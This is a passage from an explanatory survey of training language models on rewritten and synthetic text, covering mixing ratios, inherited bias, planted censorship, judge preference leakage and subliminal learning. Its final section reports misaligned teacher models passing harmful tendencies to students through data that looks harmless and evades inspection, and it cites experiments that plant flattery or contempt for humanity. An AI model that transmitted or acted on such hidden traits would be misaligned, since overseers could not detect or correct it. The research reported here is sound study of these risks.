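For each kind, the main experiments compared synthetic shares of 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% by validation loss. This loss is averaged over the tokens of text that the model hasn't trained on, and it is lower when the model gives the real next token a higher probability. The test text came from Wikipedia and from 14 collections that included books, court opinions and scientific papers.

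To compare mixtures at different corpus sizes, the researchers fitted a curve to the results for models with 1 billion parameters:

loss = B / D^β + E

D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. B and β describe how quickly the loss falls. Curves fitted on runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the results at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%.

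Rewritten text on its own was no better than web text. A mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text was much better than either, and at large budgets, models trained on it reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Mixtures with 67% rewritten text worked about as well as those with 33%.

Textbooks alone gave clearly worse results than web text. A mixture with 33% textbooks did worse than pure web text at first but overtook it after about 20 billion tokens, while a mixture with 67% stayed behind. Kang and colleagues say the textbook results are consistent with the predictions of model collapse, but the eventual gain from the 33% mixture doesn't fit that description well. The difference between textbooks and rewrites is consistent with the idea that working from a source page helps preserve variety.

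The speed-up of 5 to 10 times is impressive, but it needs some caution. Kang and colleagues don't say which budget it applies to, and their curves run to 8 trillion tokens, 40 times as many as they used to train any model. They also compare against unfiltered web text, so some of the gain may come from removing clutter, which a quality classifier could do for much less money. A developer who already filters well should expect a smaller benefit.

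Kang and colleagues trained about 400 more models to test the ratio more finely, with shares of 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 50% and 100%. For Wikipedia-style rewrites, they found the best share was about 30% at every size they tested. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in the smallest runs towards 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was under 5% for small models trained on little data and rose with scale. The search tested no shares between 20% and 50%, so the 30% figure is approximate, and the best share could be 25% or 40%.

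They also checked whether the synthetic text had lost vocabulary, and found that it used a slightly narrower range of words than Common Crawl. Models had a high loss on words that were common in the test text but rare in their training data, such as the Danish "hvor". Common Crawl had the widest coverage and the word frequencies closest to the test text, yet it didn't produce the best models. A wide vocabulary helps, but clear, well-organised text seems to matter too, and a mixture provides some of both.

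The size of the rewriter had a limited effect here as well. Rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model were better training data than those by a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further gain and did worse on the Wikipedia style. Niklaus and colleagues, who made FinePhrase, found that about 1 billion parameters was enough, but they judged the results by test scores rather than loss.

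### Why FinePhrase favoured more rewritten text

Niklaus and colleagues also arrived at a much higher mixing ratio. They varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90% in 10-point steps, kept the total at 21 billion tokens, and averaged the results over their four formats. Every share beat the best unrewritten web dataset, which scored 13.8. The highest scores, about 16.8, came at shares of 60% to 80%.

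The two groups used different measures, which probably explains much of the gap. Several of FinePhrase's tests contain questions about a passage or a table, much like its rewritten text. Validation loss on books and court opinions measures how well a model predicts ordinary prose, and rewritten text contains less of that. Careful experiments could therefore lead developers to different ratios, depending on whether they want a model that answers questions or one that imitates many kinds of writing.

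The two groups also started with different original text. Niklaus and colleagues mixed their rewrites with web pages already selected for educational value, while Kang and colleagues used unfiltered pages. Less rewriting worked better with the unfiltered pages, although messier text might be expected to need more. Unfiltered pages also contain more variety for the rewrites to displace, which may explain this result. The groups used different rewriters and prompts as well, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

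The exact ratio may not matter much. With equal amounts of rewritten and original text, the same four formats averaged 16.55 in FinePhrase's tests, only a quarter of a point below the peak, and repeated runs varied by about that much. Leaving out the original text altogether had a larger effect, but only for some formats:

| Format (rewritten by Gemma 3 1B) | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
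|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Table with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQ | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The original text added 2 points for tutorials and almost nothing for mathematics. This fits Roberts and colleagues' finding that the originals can be left out for mathematics and code. It therefore makes sense to set the ratio of rewritten to original text separately for each subject, rather than use one ratio for the whole corpus.

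Published ratios are also hard to compare because developers count synthetic data differently. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) puts the synthetic share of training tokens for Microsoft's Phi-4 at 40%, but it lists rewritten web pages separately and includes some synthetic code in another category. The 40% also came from only 290 billion unique tokens, each used about 14 times in training.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) counts differently, dividing the training data into a real stream of only original documents and a synthetic stream that holds the rewrites and another copy of the originals. The originals average 1,243 tokens and the rewrites 708. With four rewrites per document, originals would make up about 31% of the tokens in the synthetic stream, so a run that drew half its tokens from that stream would contain only about 35% rewritten text.

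### Keeping the originals

Keeping the original text in the training mix, and not only in storage, is the easiest protection against collapse, and both the theory and the large experiments support it. A developer who makes a new version of the corpus should also rewrite from the original pages again. Rewriting the previous rewrites would add new losses to the earlier ones, much as in the experiments where generated text replaced the original data.

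Adding more original text doesn't always improve a model, because that text might be poor. The choice of original text made a large difference in FinePhrase's tests. Models trained on tutorials made from good pages scored 14.30 when the tutorials were mixed with good pages and 13.61 when they were mixed with poor ones. When the tutorials were made from poor pages, the scores were 12.99 with good pages in the mix and 9.63 with poor ones. Rewriting good pages helped slightly more than adding them unchanged to the mix, and doing both worked best.

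### Editing tokens instead of rewriting

In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (ICML 2025), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) propose changing only a few words of the original text, in response to their own discouraging results with synthetic text. They had trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of human text and Cosmopedia, a large collection of textbook-style passages and stories written by an open-weight model. Perplexity generally rose with the synthetic share. On Wikipedia text, it was 24 for the model trained only on human text and 46 for the one trained only on synthetic text. On scientific papers, the smallest synthetic share lowered perplexity very slightly.

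This result is compatible with that of Kang and colleagues, who also found that more than a little textbook text harms small models. Cosmopedia resembles their textbooks more than their rewrites. Zhu and colleagues also measured how predictable each document was to a larger model, and found that the synthetic documents covered only the most predictable quarter of the range that human text covered.

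Their method, ToEdit, runs Llama 3 8B over a human-written text and calculates the probability of every token given the words before it:

- If the probability is below 99%, the token stays.
- If it is 99% or more, the model draws a new token from its eight most likely candidates.

In the sentence about "the old customs house" from the invented museum page, the model might give "house" a very high probability after "customs" and resample it. It would probably give "Herring" a low probability at the start of the sentence and leave it unchanged, so rare words survive. The process runs on a single consumer graphics card because the model reads each text only once and doesn't have to write a new one.

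For linear regression, Zhu and colleagues proved that the error stays below twice that of the first model, however many rounds of editing follow. In practice, the gains were modest. A 1-billion-parameter model that continued its training on medical text averaged 38.8 on medical tests with the original text and 40.9 with the edited version. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 56.0 and 56.5. In their comparison of thresholds on medical text, the 99% threshold scored only 38.7. The set-up may have differed, but the gap between 38.7 and 40.9 is as large as the smaller model's gain from editing.

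Such a light edit also seems unlikely to do much. If the model gives a token a probability of at least 99%, a random draw will pick the same token at least 99 times in 100. In the medical text, 27% of tokens had a probability of 90% or more, so the method probably changed fewer than 3 tokens in 1,000. This makes it very safe, but it can't remove a menu or repair a muddled paragraph. Small programs that delete lines, as in Zhou and colleagues' ProX, also preserve human wording and clean the text more thoroughly.

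### Selecting synthetic text with an outside check

Another approach is to generate a lot of text and keep only the best. Zhu and colleagues selected the synthetic passages whose words and phrases most resembled human text, but models trained on these passages did about as well as models trained on unselected synthetic text. Selection also can't add subjects that the external model never wrote about.

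Selection is more useful for removing errors, provided that the check uses information from outside the rewriter. Such checks include comparing a rewrite with its source, running generated code, and recalculating the answer to a mathematics problem. RePro's rewards for faithfulness are a partial example, since another model does much of the comparing. A rewriter that grades its own work would approve many of its mistakes. Dohmatob and colleagues observed in 2024 that researchers had begun to study such filtering as a defence against collapse, but hadn't yet rigorously tested whether it works.

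### Testing at more than one model size

Developers usually choose a mixing ratio by training small models, because a full-size test would cost too much, but the best ratio for a small model may not suit a large one. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, 67% rewritten text was slightly better than 33% as the amount of data grew but slightly worse as the models grew. Dohmatob and colleagues trained models with 12, 18 and 24 layers on purely synthetic stories. The deeper models did better with fewer than about 10 billion tokens of training and worse with more than about 30 billion.

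Niklaus and colleagues found a steadier benefit across model sizes. They trained models of four sizes, from 0.5 billion to 6.2 billion parameters, on either good web pages alone or an equal mixture of those pages and FinePhrase-style tables. The mixture raised the average score by 4.7 to 5.2 points at every size. This is good evidence that the benefit persists up to 6.2 billion parameters on tests of this kind, though leading commercial models are far larger.

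A sensible plan is to test three shares of rewritten text, such as 0%, 30% and 60%, at three model sizes. If the best share falls as the models grow, the full-size model should probably have a smaller share than worked best for the small ones. The tests should include loss on human-written documents and question answering. It also helps to measure loss separately on rare material, such as dialect or pages about small places, because an average over the whole corpus would hide its disappearance.

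### Model-written text already in the crawl

These ratios are accurate only if the developer knows which text is original. If a developer mixes 30% rewritten text with 70% web text, and models wrote a fifth of that web text, 44% of the mix is synthetic. Web publishers rarely say when they have used a model, so developers have to estimate how much of their web text is synthetic.

Two companies that sell search-marketing services published widely cited estimates in 2025 of how much new web content is model-written. Graphite ran a commercial detector on 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl and concluded that about half of newly published articles were mostly model-written, a share that had levelled off since 2024. Ahrefs ran its own detector on 900,000 new web pages and found some model-written text in 74% of them, but classed only 2.5% as entirely model-written. The figures differ partly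 because most of the pages Ahrefs examined mixed human and model writing, and the two companies used different thresholds for counting a page as model-written.

Both estimates cover new pages. A crawl also contains many older ones, so the share in a whole corpus should be lower. The models and people's use of them have changed since 2025, so the share may have changed too.

Graphite tested its detector on articles from before ChatGPT's release and found that it wrongly flagged 4.2% of them. It caught 99.4% of articles written by GPT-4o. At those error rates, if the detector flags 50% of articles, models wrote about 48% of them. But people also use other models, edit the results by hand or ask a model to polish their own draft. If these practices lowered the overall detection rate to 70%, the same 50% flagged would mean that models wrote about 70% of the articles. Nobody can measure the detection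 rate on the open web without knowing who wrote the pages.

Deleting everything a detector flags would also delete some human writing. In a 2023 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on English exam essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them as machine-written. Newer detectors may be better, but a filter with this bias would remove some of the variety that the original text is supposed to provide. Rewritten pages are also hard to label as human or machine-written, since they can combine a human author's facts with a model's sentences.

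Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers who collected their data before language models became popular have an advantage over those who start now. Anyone can still download Common Crawl's archives from before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Those pages contain plenty of machine translation, as Thompson and colleagues showed, but very little chatbot prose. They are a good source of original text on subjects that don't change quickly, and of test documents for measuring what the successor model has lost.

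## Errors, opinions and style that the successor model inherits

Too much synthetic text can make a successor model lose rare words and facts, and can also give it errors, opinions and habits that were not in the original pages. Researchers saw early examples of this in 2023, when many developers hoped to copy ChatGPT by fine-tuning small models on its answers, much as the Stanford group had copied text-davinci-003 with Alpaca.

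### Style without the knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the new models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the new models' answers as equal or better.

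The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. The last column of the table compares two separate ChatGPT answers to the same question, which gives a rough upper limit on how closely a model could match that style.

| Measure | LLaMA | Imitator | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Authoritative tone, judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answers | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

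LLaMA models fine-tuned to imitate ChatGPT did not gain its factual knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the smaller model's score fell from 17 to 10 and the larger one's from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. In one published example, an imitation model's answer to a question about machine learning had the same tidy structure as ChatGPT's, but its content was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a short fine-tuning run adds little knowledge, and that training a model on answers that go beyond its existing knowledge may teach it to guess. Narrow imitation worked much better, with about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of the test raising the two scores to 22 and 27.

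Since then, models have gained real ability from distilled reasoning. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 samples from R1, its reasoning model, and reported mathematics and coding results comparable to those of GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-mini. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 examples. Its score rose from 33.8% to 41.9% on GPQA science questions and from 77.0% to 84.6% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, but stayed at 16.7% on a harder mathematics competition.

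A thousand examples can't contain much science, so the training probably helped Qwen use knowledge it already had. That fits Gudibande and colleagues' view that the base model matters more than the amount of imitation data. Their warning that a model can copy another's style without becoming as factually accurate still applies, and it matters to anyone who judges a model by how its answers sound.

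### Why one model's mistakes repeat

The external model can influence the successor model in three ways. It may write a false statement that the successor learns as fact, such as the claim in the invented museum page that fishermen tarred the boats. It may bias the corpus by changing which people and views appear, or how the text describes them. It may also repeat habits such as stock phrases, refusals and unwarranted confidence.

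In all three cases, an error does more harm if the external model makes it consistently. Suppose that 1,000 web pages correctly date the Gallipoli landings to 25 April 1915, and a rewriter changes 5% of the dates at random. About 950 pages still give the correct date, and no single wrong date appears nearly as often. But if the rewriter has learned a wrong date and changes every page to match it, all 1,000 pages give that wrong date.

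The same applies to quality scores. If n independent scores have random errors with standard deviation σ, and all of them are off by the same amount b, then the expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ²/n

Suppose a model's scores for pages in dialect vary randomly by 1 point and are also half a point too low on average. When the scores are averaged over 10,000 pages, the variance from random error shrinks to 0.0001, but the squared bias, b², stays at 0.25. A classifier trained on the scores will learn to mark dialect down by half a point, and more labels from the same model won't correct this. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) makes the general point that a model trained on another model's predictions can benefit because the first model has smoothed out noise in the data, but it can keep the first model's persistent errors however much data it gets.

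Random errors cancel out only if a fact appears many times. A museum's founding date may appear on only one page, and if the rewriter gets it wrong there, no other page will have the correct date.

Su et al. and Almeida et al. both attributed lower general-knowledge scores to false statements, but the evidence for this is weak because rewriting changed other things too. To show that suspect text caused a trait, researchers have to train similar models with and without the text and find the trait only in those trained with it. Comparing two finished models shows only that they are similar, since both may have learned the trait from the same web pages.

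### Tilts in who appears and how

A rewriter can bias a corpus without adding false statements. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite texts by people with known traits, then used classifiers to predict those traits. After rewriting, the classifiers more often predicted that the author was older and had strong moral concerns. The shift towards older authors was large, at 1.09 standard deviations. This shows that rewriting changed the text, but not how much of the change a successor model would learn.

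In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a training set of 3,600 real biographies of men and women in six professions, including nurse and software engineer. They replaced 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the biographies with ones written by Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned the same model on each mixture. They generated the biographies with seven kinds of prompt. Six introduced bias on purpose, some openly and some through hints such as names, and the seventh was neutral.

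When the training data included synthetic biographies, the model got better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both, generally with a larger increase for men. After several rounds in which half the data was synthetic, its recommended salaries had risen for men and fallen for women.

The experiment provides causal evidence because the researchers controlled the share of synthetic text. But they asked the model for most of the bias. Each synthetic biography also replaced a real one, so some of the effect may come from losing human text. The model learned mainly from its own output, so the experiment is a poor guide to what one company's model passes on to another's.

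The result also depended on the model. When the researchers repeated the work with GPT-4o mini and 89,600 biographies, half of them synthetic, recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women. They suggest that OpenAI's training for fairness made the model favour under-represented groups, and that training on synthetic text strengthened this tendency.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) examined whether ordinary tests would reveal such a change. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on 27,752 human-written biographies, then on its own continuations of them for five rounds. After one round, a measure of how unevenly the model recognised men's and women's professions rose from 13.2 to 15.8, while its score on the MMLU exam barely moved (42.1 to 42.0). By the fifth round, the gap was 19.4 and the MMLU score was 32.1.

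The bias grew before the exam score fell, but only about one round earlier. Training on the human biographies had already widened the gap from 10.3 to 13.2, slightly more than the first synthetic round did. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples instead of continuing real ones, the gap peaked at 18.8 and then fell almost to where it started. The researchers also cite steadily improving perplexity as a sign that standard measures miss the problem. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and synthetic text is usually easier to predict.

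Inherited traits may not usually grow from one model to the next. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues planted traits such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity in a model, then fine-tuned each new model on text from the previous one. The trait grew clearly in only 12 of 270 runs with free-form documents. In most runs it faded or stayed level. With enough data, one trait lasted at least 20 rounds. When a trait did grow, the text usually became less coherent.

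Traits grew reliably only when each round used preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, and continued from the previous model's weights. A developer who trains each successor model from scratch can expect a planted trait to persist or fade rather than grow. Gender gaps may behave differently because they are statistical patterns already in the model, not personalities that someone added.

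### When the external model is better behaved than the web

An inherited tendency can also improve the successor model. Web pages contain insults and slurs, and a commercial model trained to be polite tends to leave them out when it rewrites a page. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT produced less toxic text than the original LLaMA, and that toxicity fell further as the models trained on more of ChatGPT's output. They concluded that imitation is a cheap way to copy a commercial model's safety training.

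Some of that improvement came from the imitation models learning to decline requests as ChatGPT does. The toxicity scores came from Perspective API, which is biased against African American English. A rewriter that avoids slurs may also soften accounts of the history around them.

### Censorship and political slant

Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 questions, mostly about Chinese politics, that other leading models would answer but DeepSeek's R1 would not. They asked the same questions of the six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. These models censored 0.15% to 0.30% of their answers, probably because the training examples included very few censored answers.

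They then added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to the 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned Qwen on the result. With 10 such answers, the model censored 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 30, it censored 95.5% and began censoring other sensitive subjects too. Scores on mathematics and science hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the censorship. The added answers were the only planned difference between the models, so this is strong evidence that they caused it.

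Searching the data for refusals would have missed almost all of R1's censored answers, because only 2.7% of them were open refusals. The rest were stock statements praising China or repeating the government's position. Missing pages are even harder to find, because they leave no suspicious text behind. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's commercial service sometimes returned an error message instead of an answer on sensitive Chinese topics. If a cleaning program skips failed requests, those pages will disappear from the corpus.

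Slanted text can also change a model's answers on topics the text does not cover. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports this effect in GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning on economics text with either a right-wing or a left-wing slant. One model trained on right-wing text attributed racial disparities mainly to differences in skills and preferences, and models trained on left-wing text showed some openness to political violence. A comparison with balanced text helps to show that the slant caused the change. But the researchers chose the slant deliberately and published the most extreme answers, so an ordinary rewriter's mild preferences would probably have a much smaller effect.

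A change in a model's political test score isn't enough to show that it inherited a political slant. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning and prompt wording each significantly affected such scores. A fair test therefore needs a second model for comparison, fine-tuned on similar text without the slant.

A Chinese-language successor model could also acquire a pro-government slant from original web pages, even if its external model had none. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Models were also more favourable to governments when answering in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The paper calls this cross-national result correlational, but its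 further studies traced the cause to state media in the training data.

### Fingerprints that survive rewriting

Each model also has a recognisable way of writing. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five models (versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) and trained a classifier to tell which model had written each one. It was right for 97.1% of new answers, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. ChatGPT favoured words such as "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on".

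| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers with punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

The paraphrase result matters most for data cleaning. Even after another model had reworded the answers, a classifier trained on the paraphrases could still identify which model wrote the originals, presumably from what the answers included and how they explained things. Rewriting a ChatGPT-generated web page with a different model won't remove every trace of ChatGPT.

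Sun and colleagues also showed that fine-tuning passes these habits on. They fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT conversations, and the classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's. The classifier distinguished the copies with 98.9% accuracy. Since both copies started from the same model, the difference must have come from the data.

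Their comparison of finished commercial models is much weaker evidence. When they trained a classifier without any examples from Grok, it labelled 82.8% of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's. But the classifier had to choose among the models it was trained on, and its choice couldn't show which model had learned from the other. In a similar test, 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers were attributed to Phi-4, a later model.

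Some stylistic habits are easy to find and remove. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) includes a prompt for checking synthetic messages that were meant to read as if human users wrote them. The model generating them sometimes broke character and inserted a remark such as "As an AI language model", or reasoning about whether to comply. The checking model has to quote the offending words, so a person can quickly confirm each case. A tone of unearned confidence is harder to check this way because it isn't tied to a particular phrase.

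### Models that call themselves ChatGPT

A successor model may inherit a mistaken identity. The Chinese company iFlytek's model Spark once appeared to tell a user that OpenAI had developed it, and Google's Gemini Pro identified itself in Chinese as a Baidu model. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found this confusion in 7 of 27 models. *Just Ask* (2026) found it in 11 of 41, which most often named OpenAI, followed by DeepSeek and Anthropic.

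Researchers disagree about what such slips mean. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) treats them as one measure of how much a model has learned from another, and Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, argue that distillation passes on a model's description of itself. Li, Zhuang and colleagues attribute the slips to hallucination, because the confused models' outputs differed greatly from those of the models they named. Those differences make it unlikely that a company had renamed someone else's model, but they don't rule out training on some of the other model's answers, which would leave many differences in place.

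These surveys show that models resemble each other, but they don't establish why. The web is full of ChatGPT conversations, so any model trained on recent pages has many examples in its training data of assistants saying they were made by OpenAI. GPT-4 has called itself GPT-3, which older web pages could easily explain.

Naseh and colleagues give an example that comes closer to showing cause. One of DeepSeek's six smaller models introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1, although all six were built from versions of Qwen or Llama. The new name almost certainly came from the fine-tuning data, but DeepSeek may have wanted the model to use it. A wrong name is mostly useful to developers as a warning that the corpus contains unfiltered chatbot answers.

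### A judge that favours its own students

Inherited style can also distort the test meant to detect it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that a model acting as judge tends to favour another model trained on the judge's output.

They gave the same 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. Each large model then judged contests between the copies. For each copy, the researchers compared its win rate under its own teacher, W_own, with its win rate under the other teacher, W_other:

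leakage = (W_own − A) / A, where A = (W_own + W_other) / 2

The leakage score for a pair of teachers is the average of their two copies' scores. If each copy won 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score would be 20%. The table averages the results from two common sets of questions.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B copies | Qwen 2.5 14B copies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
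| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect was large in pairs that included Gemini and almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama, perhaps because those two models favor similar answers. It grew with the share of synthetic text in the training data, with no clear safe threshold.

Using a relative of the teacher as the judge reduced the problem but didn't always remove it. With Mistral as the student and GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when close relatives of the teachers judged, and to 2.8% when more distant relatives did. The score was still about 20% when the training data came from a model that had learned from the judge.

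The judges didn't seem to recognise their students. When asked to identify them, the judges did no better than chance, although a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Preference leakage therefore differs from models' preference for themselves by name, which *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found to depend on which model they take themselves to be. Hiding the competitors' names won't prevent preference leakage.

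Language models used as judges tend to favor models trained on their own or a related model's output, and this may have affected some well-known results. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, so some of its lead in the instruction back-translation tests could come from bias in GPT-4, which judged them. Li, Sun and colleagues found that three Vicuna models ranked on average 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 than on one based on people's votes, though three models are too few to prove much. Their training experiments all fine-tuned models on answers, so the effect may be weaker for a model pretrained on rewritten web pages.

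### What developers can do

Using several external models is the most direct protection against systematic errors. If four models each rewrite a quarter of the pages and only one gets the date of Gallipoli wrong, three quarters of the pages keep the right date. The evidence for this is indirect. Li, Sun and colleagues found less favouritism when they mixed one teacher's answers with text from several other models. The models should come from different families. Sun and colleagues' classifier correctly identified which of four unrelated open-weight models wrote a text 96.3% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time with four sizes of Qwen, which suggests that models from one family share many habits. Even unrelated models were trained on many of the same web pages, so they will share some mistakes.

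The developer can also ask the rewriter to preserve more of the source. A suitable instruction might be:

Keep the writer's opinions, doubts and dialect. Don't make the text more neutral, more formal or more certain than the original.

This costs almost nothing, but there is little evidence that it works, and prompts have a limited effect on a model's style. When Sun and colleagues told models to write plain text without formatting, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

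Comparing the text before and after the external model has worked on it can reveal imbalances before training. Software can count how often men and women appear in each profession, which places the text mentions and how much of it is in dialect. But balanced counts don't guarantee that the successor model will treat groups equally. With the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of Li, Chen and colleagues' six professions, yet the model trained on synthetic biographies got worse at recognising women's professions. The successor model therefore needs to be tested on each group and compared with a model trained on the original text. Filters that remove dialect can cause a similar imbalance before any rewriting begins.

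Repairing biased data afterwards is less reliable. Li, Chen and colleagues tried labelling synthetic examples as possibly biased, masking words that identified a group, and adding a training penalty for differences between real and synthetic text. Each method helped with some tasks and kinds of bias, but none helped with all of them.

The model used as a judge in evaluation should come from a different family from every model that wrote training data, which the developer can ensure only with provenance records. Tests with definite answers are safer still, and mathematics questions showed the least preference leakage. Human judges are useful if they know the subject, but the crowd workers in Gudibande and colleagues' study were also misled by ChatGPT's style.

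If no unrelated judge is available, the developer can measure the judge's bias on examples that people have already labelled and adjust its scores. In one test, this cut the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points, while telling the judge to be fair didn't reduce it (18.3 points). Paraphrasing the answers before judging roughly halved the leakage between GPT-4o and a newer Gemini model in one experiment but didn't help in the test with human labels.

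Checks on the data can catch a trait only if it is visible in the text. *Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment in which models with different attitudes to harmful requests answered the same science and reasoning questions. The researchers trained new models on only the correct answers, to test whether the attitudes would carry over even though the data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

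## Traits passed on through data that shows no sign of them

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a behavioural trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. An attitude that carried over through correct science answers would be an example. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in a 2025 preprint, *Subliminal Learning*, and *Nature* published a later version in April 2026. They call the model that writes the data the teacher and the model trained on it the student. In data cleaning, the external model is the teacher and the successor model is the student.

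### Owls in lists of numbers

The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The researchers told one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. Its answers looked like "285, 574, 384", and software removed any that broke a strict format. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without mentioning owls, and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was.

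The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A second student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. It served as a control because fine-tuning on number lists could by itself have changed which animals the model named.

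The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning about mathematics problems, which are much closer to real training data. In the most worrying version, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. Cloud and colleagues kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and looked harmless. The student trained on this reasoning still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Misalignment also passed through number lists, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

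Cloud and colleagues searched the data for signs of the traits by reading many examples, asking language models to find the traits, and placing examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them. None of these methods reliably revealed the traits. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5, so the lists probably contained patterns specific to one model and no general clue about owls. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI trained from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model.

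In the preprint's summary, the effect occurs only when the teacher and student start from the same base model. The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, also allows for "behaviourally matched" base models. It adds that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and training data came from as well as how the models behave. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that favourite animals are very simple traits and that the mechanism is still unclear.

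The effect has been reproduced in open-weight models, but it varies by model and trait. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the animal experiment and added actors and politicians. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that loved them. Gemma showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Mistral's Ministral showed almost none. The group couldn't repeat the original GPT-4.1 experiments because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service used in them.

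### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved that something like this should happen in neural networks generally. Suppose that teacher and student begin with identical parameters, θ₀. The teacher takes one very small training step, Δ_T, towards some goal, such as liking owls. The student then takes one very small step, Δ_S, that brings its outputs closer to the teacher's on some input x. The theorem concludes that

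Δ_T · Δ_S ≥ 0

The dot product is positive when two steps point partly in the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point away from each other. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever x is, whether a list of numbers, a news story or random noise.

The reason is short if the student's training minimises squared error. Let J be the table of how much each output on x changes when each parameter changes, and let c be a positive number that depends on the size of the student's step. For very small steps:

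```
change in the teacher's output on x:  J Δ_T
student's step:                       Δ_S = c Jᵀ J Δ_T
agreement between the steps:          Δ_T · Δ_S = c |J Δ_T|²
```

The last line contains a square, which can't be negative. The student copies the teacher's change in output by adjusting the parameters that affect that output. Because the two models started out identical, these are the same parameters through which the teacher's change affected its output. If the models had started from different parameters, the student would have a different J, the last line would no longer contain a square, and the result could be negative.

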